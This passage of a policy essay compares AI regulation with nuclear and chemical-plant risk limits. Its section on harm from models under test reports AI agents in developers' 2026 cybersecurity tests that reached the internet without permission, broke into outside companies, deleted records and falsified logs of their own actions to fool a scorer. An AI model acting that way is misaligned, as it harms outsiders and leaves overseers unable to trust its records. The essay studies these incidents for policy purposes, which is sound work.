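The safety goals also leave out much of what people fear about reactors. They limit individual risk, so the limit is the same whether 500 people live nearby or 500,000. In 1980 the advisory committee also proposed limits on societal risk, with extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once, but the NRC left these out of its final numerical goals. The goals also exclude sabotage and land contamination. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but its radiation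 killed nobody promptly, so even an accident of that size could happen without breaching the first American goal. The NRC's staff asked afterwards whether to develop a policy on property damage, but in 2013 the commissioners chose to improve the guidance on costs and benefits instead.

### Britain's two levels

Britain also built reactors before it explained how much risk it would tolerate from them. Its first commercial-scale station, Calder Hall, opened in 1956. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, later recommended that the government explain nuclear risks to the public. In February 1988, the Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated both nuclear sites and ordinary workplaces, published its first account of how much risk was tolerable.

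The levels now in use appear in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE regards a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Below the lower level, the operator must still take reasonably practicable precautions, but inspectors would not usually ask for more.

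HSE chose the lower level, below which a reactor's risk counts as broadly acceptable, partly by looking at everyday technologies. It estimated that electricity exposes people in Britain to a risk of death of about one in a million a year, and observed that people accept this risk for the benefits of electricity. The level for reactors is about the same, so on this point comparing AI to electricity or to a nuclear plant leads to the same number.

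If everyone in a town of 100,000 faced the upper limit of one in 10,000 a year, ten of them would die every year. But HSE says that its limits "rarely bite", because it set them for the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do far better. It also calls them guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. Its inspectors start by expecting established good practice, whatever the risk estimate.

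The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over HSE's nuclear work, makes the operator responsible for producing a safety case. According to ONR guidance, inspectors judge the case against a set of principles that include numerical targets for accidents and radiation doses. Each target has a basic safety level and a more demanding objective. In a safety report, EDF, the company building a reactor at Hinkley Point, compared its design with the objectives. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* treats meeting the objectives as support for the ALARP argument, but the company still had to make that argument. ONR has been consulting on a new edition of the principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

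The American goal for prompt deaths, five in 10 million, is 200 times stricter than Britain's upper limit. But a British operator arguably faces the tougher regime, because ALARP is a legal duty.

### Who uses one in ten million?

Stuart Russell's argument about extinction starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million a year. A table compiled by Zamalloa-Chion from a document of the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, makes it possible to check that figure against national targets:

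| Country | Core damage, per reactor-year | Large release, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Canada | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| France | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Russia | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

France and Russia use one in ten million as their target for a large release of radioactive material, which happens only if the core is damaged and the containment also fails or lets the material escape. No country in the table uses that figure for core damage, which is what a meltdown means. Three Mile Island was a meltdown without a large release. Russell's figure is therefore a real target, but for a rarer event than a meltdown. Applied to a meltdown, it is 1,000 times stricter than the American benchmark.

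The countries also differ in what they count as a large release and in how binding their targets are for operators, so the table is only a rough guide to which is strictest.

### The accident record

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one reactor per 4,000 reactor-years. If Fukushima counts as one accident, because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors, the rate is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years.

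Both rates are worse than the American benchmark of one in 10,000, but three accidents are too few to show that reactors as a group have missed it. If every reactor had exactly met the benchmark, the expected number of accidents by now would be two, and the chance of three or more would be about one in three. The stricter target of one in 100,000 fits the record much less well. The expected number would be 0.2, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 900.

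The record on large radioactive releases looks worse. Chernobyl and Fukushima amount to one such release every 10,000 reactor-years, ten times the rate that the United States and Japan aim for.

The rate depends on which accidents are counted. Some fuel also melted at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Adding these three reactors raises the rate to one in 2,500. However, most reactors in the record have designs that predate all of these targets, and the Chernobyl reactor lacked the kind of containment building that Western plants have. Newer designs may well be safer, but they haven't run long enough to prove it.

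Recalculation can also change the estimated risk of an individual plant a good deal. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, compared two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The newer plant, Watts Bar, was first calculated to be about 13 times more likely to have an accident than the other, Sequoyah. After recalculation, the difference was only a factor of two. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in plants designed by General Electric had been much less reliable in practice than stated in the risk assessments.

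### Chemical works

HSE proposed a limit on societal risk for large industrial sites in Britain, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. A site at that limit would have about a 1% chance of such an accident over 50 years.

The figure came from Canvey Island, on the Thames estuary, where homes are close to large oil and gas installations. HSE studied the danger there, Parliament discussed its reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after the companies had made improvements. HSE then based the limit for other sites on the risk the government had accepted at Canvey Island, rather than on a separately chosen safe level.

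HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the level. If all 50 were exactly at the limit, Britain could expect an accident of this kind at one of them about once a century. Exceeding the level did not automatically close a site, because operators and inspectors still had to consider what improvements were practicable. Companies have also struggled to use the numbers. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises industry practice.

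HSE is much stricter about new housing near an existing plant. It generally advises a local authority against a significant development if residents would face a risk of death above one in 100,000 a year. That threshold is a tenth of the upper limit for people who already live beside a hazard. Refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with rebuilding a chemical works.

The Netherlands comes closest to the popular picture of strict limits fixed in advance. Dutch officials had used numerical limits in planning since the 1980s, and the government gave them legal force in 2004, after a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede and killed 23 people. Unlike HSE's figures, the limit for new houses, schools and hospitals is binding. They cannot be built where a hazardous site would expose someone who stayed there all year to a risk of death above one in a million.

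The Dutch also developed a guide for societal risk, in which the acceptable frequency of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths. An accident killing ten people could happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one killing 100 no more than once in ten million. For 50 deaths the formula gives once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's limit. Local authorities could exceed the guide if they explained why, so it was not an absolute limit.

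European Union law on major chemical accidents does not set a numerical limit for either kind of risk. The current law is usually called the Seveso directive, after a town near Milan where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. It applies to sites that hold more than a given quantity of a dangerous substance. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine needs a policy for preventing major accidents, and one with 25 tonnes also needs a detailed safety report. The operator must describe how major accidents could happen, show that it has taken the necessary measures, and submit the report before a new site starts up. The authorities must ban a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient. Each country decides whether to use numerical limits in applying these rules, which is why Dutch and British practice could differ so much when both countries belonged to the EU.

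American rules for chemical plants are looser still. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress told federal agencies to write rules for preventing chemical accidents. A company that handles large quantities of listed substances must study what could go wrong, correct the problems it finds and repeat the study every five years. It must also work out how far a worst-case release would spread. The rules set no maximum acceptable risk, and the company generally doesn't need federal approval of its analysis before starting operations.

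A list of regulated substances can also leave out a dangerous one. In 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people and wrecking a nearby nursing home. The depot had filed a federal plan for its ammonia, but ammonium nitrate was not on the list of substances that required one. Because standards for chemical works differ between countries, anyone who wants AI companies to meet them has to say which country's standards they mean. Under Dutch rules an AI company would have to meet a numerical limit on risk, while under American rules it would mostly have to study its own hazards and act on what it found.

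### How reactor operators inspected one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations improved American reactors without setting any limit on risk. Reactor companies set up this peer-review body nine months after Three Mile Island because they realised that a serious accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them.

The institute's teams spend about two weeks at each plant every couple of years. They watch operators at work, examine maintenance and interview staff. They compare the plant with the best in the industry, whereas an NRC inspector checks that it meets the regulations. The institute then gives the plant a confidential grade. It has also announced grades at meetings of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant heard its grade in front of his peers. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's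 insurer takes them into account.

The institute's confidential pressure did not always work. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and shut the plant down in 1987. The institute's president then took his complaints to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two top executives soon left.

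By 2000 the average American reactor had less than one unplanned automatic shutdown a year, compared with several in the early 1980s. Plants that had produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 were producing close to 90%. The institute probably contributed to these improvements, but the NRC was also tightening its rules in the same years, and electricity markets had begun to reward plants that ran reliably.

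In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the thick steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. Both the institute and the NRC had inspected the plant repeatedly and missed the damage, so adding peer review to government inspection did not guarantee that one would catch what the other missed. The institute's successes also depended on the NRC, which could close a plant if its owner ignored the institute's advice.

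### The argument that nuclear rules are too strict

Critics have complained for decades that nuclear regulation causes deaths by keeping people dependent on dirtier fuels. The NRC's advisory committee gave this some support in 1980 by citing an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generates, which is what a large reactor produces in a little over a year. The committee proposed a goal of fewer than two cancer deaths for the same output from a nuclear plant. If a stricter rule stops a reactor from being built and a coal plant runs instead, the rule could easily cause more deaths than it prevents.

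The other main complaint concerns low doses of radiation. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. Suppose 100,000 people each receive 10 millisieverts, about the dose from one hospital body scan. At the usual estimate of a 5% risk of fatal cancer per 1,000 millisieverts, the model predicts 50 extra deaths (100,000 × 10 ÷ 1,000 × 0.05). But around 20,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so researchers could not detect another 50.

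Critics argue that cells repair slight radiation damage, so low doses might cause no harm. American rules also require companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the counterpart of Britain's ALARP. If the critics are right, companies are spending money to prevent harm that doesn't exist.

In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider both the model and the ALARA standard. He also told it to decide within 18 months on any application to build and run a new reactor, and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. In the order, he complained that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Those two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were finished about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, but poor planning and construction caused much of the delay.

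Guerra and Khlaaf responded to this and related measures in *Fission for Algorithms*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They accept that the effects of low doses are uncertain, but point out that some studies suggest a higher risk than the linear model does, while critics of the model tend to cite the ones that suggest a lower risk. International scientific bodies have repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept the model, partly because the alternatives lack good data on people exposed to low doses. The order called the model unscientific but offered no tested replacement.

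Guerra and Khlaaf also worry about who now makes the decisions. Since February 2025 the White House has overseen rules written by the NRC, which used to be independent. The Department of Energy has started a pilot programme in which companies can build and run test reactors without an NRC licence, and the NRC has agreed to concentrate on new risks if companies later submit those designs for approval. Guerra and Khlaaf trace much of the pressure for these changes to AI companies, which want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. Some also invest in the firms that would supply their reactors. Politicians give the AI industry, which Robinson wants run like nuclear power, as one of their reasons for relaxing nuclear rules.

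The complaint about strictness is mainly about the NRC's detailed rules rather than its safety goals. When the commissioners reviewed a sample of plants in 1990, they found that the plants did better than the health goals required, and said this might or might not mean that the regulations were too cautious. Critics can fairly cite that finding as evidence that the rules are too strict. Relaxing them would not necessarily make a plant miss the goals, but it would reduce the margin that protects against errors in the risk estimates.

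Plants have not always met the detailed rules either. The Union of Concerned Scientists says in *UCS's Standard for Nuclear Power Safety* that nearly four dozen of the reactors then operating had never complied with fire protection rules the NRC adopted in 1981. The group says it has had to ask the NRC to enforce existing rules more often than to write stricter ones.

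## Whether the hazard lies in the AI model or in its uses

The owners of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia needed a licence before they could start its reactors. The maker of a toaster that runs on the plant's electricity normally just sends samples to a laboratory for testing, and people can use the toaster without permission. Few people find this inconsistent, because the two machines are dangerous in different ways. A meltdown would endanger the plant's neighbours however customers used the electricity, and a faulty toaster can start a kitchen fire however its electricity was generated.

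Someone who compares AI to electricity can accept strict rules for the facilities that produce AI and lighter ones for the products that run on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay placed most of the danger in the uses. On that view, a model is like the current in a wire, harmless until someone connects it to something that matters. But if a model can hurt outsiders while its developer is still training or testing it, the developer resembles a reactor operator, and rules for customers come too late. The same model could pose risks both during development and through its uses.

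Governments often put the same thing into several legal classes. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that American officials treat Bitcoin as property when they tax it and as a commodity when they regulate its markets. They see this as a sign of confusion about what Bitcoin is, but tax collectors and market regulators have different problems to solve, as do people who inspect reactors and people who inspect toasters.

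The electricity system is a poor guide to AI in one respect. The current that leaves a nuclear plant carries none of the plant's radioactivity, so the reactor's regulator can ignore how people use the electricity. But a copy of an AI model has the same abilities wherever it runs, unless its developer adds safeguards that limit them. A model that could help someone make a weapon is more like enriched uranium, which governments try to control wherever it goes.

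| Where the harm starts | Example with AI | Closest counterpart in the electricity system | Who is best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the developer | Agents under test break into another company | An accident at a reactor | The developer |
| In an ability that travels with the model | A model helps a novice make a pathogen | Stolen enriched uranium | The developer before release; afterwards, suppliers of materials and other defenders |
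| In a particular use | A hospital relies on a tool that misses sepsis | A toaster that catches fire | The product's maker and the hospital |

Some failures show up only in use. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mention "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had apparently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Inspectors at the company could easily have made the same mistake, so even with a strict rule for developers, someone would still have to regulate the uses.

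### Harm from models under test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it could remove confidential information from what they published.

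According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

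Other companies suffered lesser intrusions. In an update that July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says this did not affect its products or its customers' data. None of this improved the agents' test scores.

An internal research model drove most of the attack. No customer had it, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI distinguished from the unreleased model, also took part, so not every model involved was unreleased. But the Sol agents were also running in OpenAI's tests, without the full safeguards used for models available to outside users.

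The trouble had begun earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and within two weeks an agent had reached the internet without permission.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it then checked the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In all of these runs, the model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the access was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that had built the test environments.

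Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

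Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abandon its task. Anthropic's reports do not always show whether a run took place before or after the model's release, but they make clear that the harm came from Anthropic's own testing programme and that no customer gave the instructions.

All these models were running with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have, because the companies wanted to know the most a model could do and safeguards would have hidden it. Anthropic later checked and concluded that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. A model may therefore be most dangerous while its developer is testing it, much as a chemical plant may hold a substance in a more hazardous form than it sells.

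Before releasing a model, a developer may use it for work as well as test it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a METR report from November 2026, which found that Anthropic's staff were using several unreleased models in their own research. Employees with access to the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates are informal and may well be too high, but they suggest that the staff rely heavily on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this deployment, since the staff are using the model for important work. Their claim that risk comes mainly from deployment would then still hold, but a limit on uses would have to cover the developer's own use.

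### The case that these were ordinary security failures

A more reassuring reading is that the companies guarded their test systems badly and that little harm resulted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs of trouble and failed to act on others. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, also points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

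OpenAI's own timeline supports them. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission. The people who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of this, so they repaired the affected system and the company resumed testing. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that led the company to its own agents.

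There is also little sign of malice. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. In July Anthropic called its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic put most of the blame on the open internet connection and on the models' belief that everything they encountered was part of the exercise.

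By September Anthropic had partly changed its mind. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, editing the evidence shown to the model to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they reran Opus 4.7's incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. They also found that the research model might have stopped by chance, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

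Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That is an improvement, but a 30% failure rate would still be alarming at a nuclear plant. Anthropic is cautious about both figures because models may behave differently on the real internet.

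The September findings weaken the reassuring reading without refuting it. An ordinary program left connected to the internet by mistake does not start looking for companies to attack. The open connection gave these models an opportunity, and their behaviour turned it into damage. However, the models had been told to break into something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. OpenAI's experience is less comforting, because some of the misconduct OpenAI describes began in training runs that had nothing to do with hacking Hugging Face.

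Even if bad security explains all the incidents, the failures happened at the developers and a contractor, and the victims were outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Leaving a valve open at a chemical plant is also an ordinary failure, and European governments make operators of large plants plan for such failures because they can cause serious accidents. This reassuring explanation is therefore an argument about how strict the rules for developers should be. If familiar precautions would have prevented the incidents, a government could require them, as Kapoor and Narayanan now partly accept, without asking for proof that a disaster is extremely unlikely.

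The stronger objection to the nuclear comparison is that the damage was small and nobody died. The incidents do show that a developer's accident can reach anyone with a computer on the internet, so the equivalent of the zone around a reactor would have no boundary. Hugging Face also distributes models and data to many other organisations, so the agents could have done far more damage if they had tampered with its files. But they didn't, and stolen credentials are far less serious than mass casualties.

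OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it "might be the last one we get". The investigators' findings give some grounds for that pessimism. At least 20% of the agents they examined expressed clear interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions, and about 7% of the logs contained falsified entries. The falsifications were small, and the agents wrote that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, but society needs accurate records of early accidents to learn from them.

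Detection was slow even without concealment. According to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the earliest incident Anthropic had reported by then went undetected for about three months. The January incident took about seven months to come to light, and Anthropic began looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure. The two victims Anthropic was able to reach in July had noticed nothing.

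A government could respond by regulating a developer's dangerous activities instead of the whole company. Chemical regulations already work this way, since a site's duties depend on what it handles and how much of it. A company that wanted to test a model's hacking ability without safeguards might first have to show that the test system was sealed off, while its work on translation or tutoring continued as before. Such a rule would have covered the Anthropic incidents but missed the beginning of OpenAI's, which took place in training that its managers had not thought of as dangerous.

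### Whether models help novices with biology

Misuse raises a different problem, because the harm happens far from the developer and someone else intends it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, the danger lies in what the criminal does with an innocent-looking answer. With biological weapons, the danger lies partly in the model if it gives people an ability they could not get from a search engine.

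A randomised trial has tested something close to this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Between June and August 2025, one group could use large language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

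The AI did not help more people complete the core of the work. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time even if AI made no difference.

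When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. People with AI also tended to get further through a task, even if they didn't finish it.

This is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It fits the argument in Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that information alone is not enough. But so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about ten people would have finished instead of five, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

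Developers have grown more worried about newer models. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology in the system card, or safety report, it published with the model in February 2026. OpenAI uses that level for models that might give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and it can apply the level as a precaution, without proof that a model provides such help. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons.

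Neither system card contradicts the trial. Anthropic's warning concerns people with money and expertise, who may already have the practical skills the novices lacked. Their main obstacle could be missing knowledge, which a model can supply. The developers are also assessing their own products, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, so it isn't clear how much of the novices' difficulty a better model would remove.

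The evidence on biology therefore supports limits on both DNA orders and AI models. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA regardless of what any model can do. A developer can add safeguards before release if tests show that a model supplies something an attacker would otherwise lack. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a useful test, in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI and see where existing defences fail.

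### When anyone can download the model

A rule for developers depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, users can retrain it without the company's knowledge so that it stops refusing requests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

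This makes a nuclear-style licence much less effective against misuse. If an AI regulator took 18 months to review a closed model that was otherwise ready for release, as the NRC may now take for a reactor, open-weight developers abroad who faced no such rule would publish an equally capable model about 14 months before the regulator decided. Even a quick review would protect the public only until open-weight models caught up. Reactor regulators don't have this problem, because a reactor can't be copied and shared online.

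The four-month gap is an estimate for general ability, and it could be longer or shorter for a particular danger. For example, an open-weight developer might remove hazardous biology from its training data, producing a model that writes excellent software but knows little about viruses. A gap of a few months can also be useful, because defenders can use a closed model to repair software flaws before an open-weight model can find them.

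Open-weight models also complicate the lesson of the July break-in. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safeguards, and anyone who downloads a model can run it that way permanently. Any of these users could then have the same kind of accident, without a security team or a regulator watching. A government that licensed only the largest developers would supervise a shrinking share of the places where an accident could start.

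Rules for those developers are still useful. The developers usually reach a new ability first, when nobody yet knows how a model with that ability will behave, and they can run thousands of agents at once. A rule requiring them to test safely would have prevented the harm in July whether or not a similar open-weight model appeared in November.

Restricting open-weight models would also hinder defenders. Hugging Face analysed the break-in largely with its own AI and, according to OpenAI, used open-source models to reconstruct what had happened. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. His company makes its money from open models, so he has an interest in saying so, but in this case it did understand the attack partly because it could run a capable model itself.

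### How current law divides the matter

The European Union's AI Act regulates both uses and models. A company that supplies AI for a listed high-risk use, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, will have to manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. It will have to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify that level. Lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

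This approach works best when a product has a known purpose. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that safety standards first require the maker to define a system's intended use and its limits. They found that most existing AI standards predate general-purpose models and suit narrower systems. The developer of a general-purpose model also has to consider how people might foreseeably use it against the developer's wishes, and methods for identifying such uses are still immature.

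The Act deals with this through a separate set of duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has such risk. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the computers that hold it against attack. These duties apply however customers use the model, so in this respect the developer resembles an installation's operator, although it does not need a licence. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to set their own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable.

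OpenAI's internal model shows a likely gap in the Act, which generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The duties for systemic risk can apply earlier to a model that a company plans to sell, but OpenAI never meant to sell this one. European regulators might find another way to regulate it, but a law built around products will have difficulty with a model that never becomes one. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite research showing that AI rules in general concentrate on the later stages of a system's life, such as deployment and monitoring.

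American states have come closer to regulating the developer as a site. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which would cover a model that no customer sees. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of large developers. An auditor might have noticed that the OpenAI staff who saw the first signs of trouble in May had not made clear to the people handling security in July how important those signs were. Good auditors look for that kind of failure, but they can miss problems, as inspectors missed the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

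None of these laws states a numerical risk tolerance. The EU's figure of 10^25 measures computation rather than risk. California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. HSE's limit for British industrial sites uses the same number of deaths but also sets a maximum frequency, which California's law does not. In Illinois, an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises but has no legal figure for how much danger may remain.

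## What a numerical risk limit would demand of AI, and whether it could be checked

Lawmakers who wanted a numerical limit on the risk from AI could borrow one from the regulators of nuclear reactors or chemical plants. To show what such limits would require, this section applies them to two hypothetical accidents. In one, an AI system kills a million people, and in the other it kills everyone, about eight billion people. No regulator has applied its limits to accidents like these, so the results below are arithmetic on published figures and not anyone's policy.

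### Two imaginary accidents

HSE, the British safety regulator, sets its upper limit on a member of the public's risk of death at one in 10,000 a year. If an accident would kill everyone, each person's risk equals the chance of the accident. The limit would therefore allow a one in 10,000 chance of human extinction each year, or about 1% a century. The limit is even looser for an accident that kills a million people. If the victims could be anyone on Earth, a given person has a one in 8,000 chance of being among them, so the accident could happen in four years out of five before anyone's risk reached the limit (8,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.8).

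HSE never meant its limit on individual risk to cover accidents that could kill everyone. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of human extinction exposes each person to the same risk as 800,000 separate deaths a year, which humanity would survive. Accidents that could cause extinction therefore need a limit on societal risk.

HSE's limit on societal risk allows a large industrial site to cause an accident that kills 50 or more people no more than once in 5,000 years. Extending that limit to a million deaths requires deciding how fast the permitted frequency should fall as deaths rise. The simplest choice is to make it fall in proportion, so that frequency multiplied by deaths is always 0.01 (50 ÷ 5,000). The limit is then one in 100 million a year for a million deaths and one in 800 billion a year for eight billion. Under the Dutch guide, the frequency falls with the square of the deaths, which gives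 far lower limits.

| Standard | Yearly chance allowed: a million people anywhere | Yearly chance allowed: everyone |
|---|---|---|
| British upper limit on individual risk (1 in 10,000) | 4 in 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| American death rate from electricity (1 in 740,000), a record and not a limit | 1 in 93 | 1 in 740,000 |
| US nuclear goal for prompt deaths (5 in 10 million) | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2 million |
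| Stuart Russell's proposal | No figure | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |
| British limit on societal risk, extended in proportion to deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 800 billion |
| Dutch guide on societal risk, extended by the square of deaths | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

When applied to extinction, the two British limits differ by a factor of 80 million, although the same regulator proposed both. Requiring AI to be no deadlier than electricity would be 74 times stricter than holding it to HSE's individual risk limit for people living near a reactor, and less than three times looser than holding it to the American nuclear goal.

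Calling AI a hazardous installation therefore hardly narrows the numerical limit. The limit depends much more on whether it covers individual or societal risk, and on how much extra weight it gives large accidents.

The limit also depends on what counts as a site. The last two rows treat all the AI in the world as one chemical works, but Britain has about 1,400 major-hazard sites, and HSE's limit applies to each of them. If the world's AI counted as 1,400 sites, its combined limit for extinction would be about one in 570 million a year, which happens to fall within Russell's range. An AI company could reasonably argue that a technology used in every industry should be allowed more risk than a single chemical site.

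Even so, the stricter limits would affect decisions that companies may already be making. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system and so accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody obtains a biological weapon. If that increase applies each year, and one such weapon in 100 would kill a million people, the release adds a one in a million yearly chance of a million deaths, which is 100 times the extended British limit.

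### Extending a limit from 50 deaths to eight billion

There are good reasons to distrust the figure of one in 800 billion. HSE's limit came from ministers' judgement about Canvey Island, where they knew what the oil and gas installations were for and could insist on improvements. No minister has made a comparable judgement about extinction, which would mean eight billion deaths, 160 million times the 50 in that limit.

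The proportional rule also assumes that killing eight billion people is exactly 160 million times as bad as killing 50. After an explosion at a chemical works, survivors can rebuild, compensate the bereaved and write better rules, but extinction would leave no survivors and no later generations. This is a reason to set a limit even stricter than the proportional one.

But a limit that strict makes little sense given the other dangers people face. Russell took the background risk of extinction from asteroids and similar hazards to be about one in 100 million a year, which is 8,000 times the limit of one in 800 billion. An AI system that helped astronomers cut that background risk by 1% would prevent 80 times as much extinction risk as the limit allowed it to create. A regulator who enforced the limit without counting that benefit could leave humanity in more danger.

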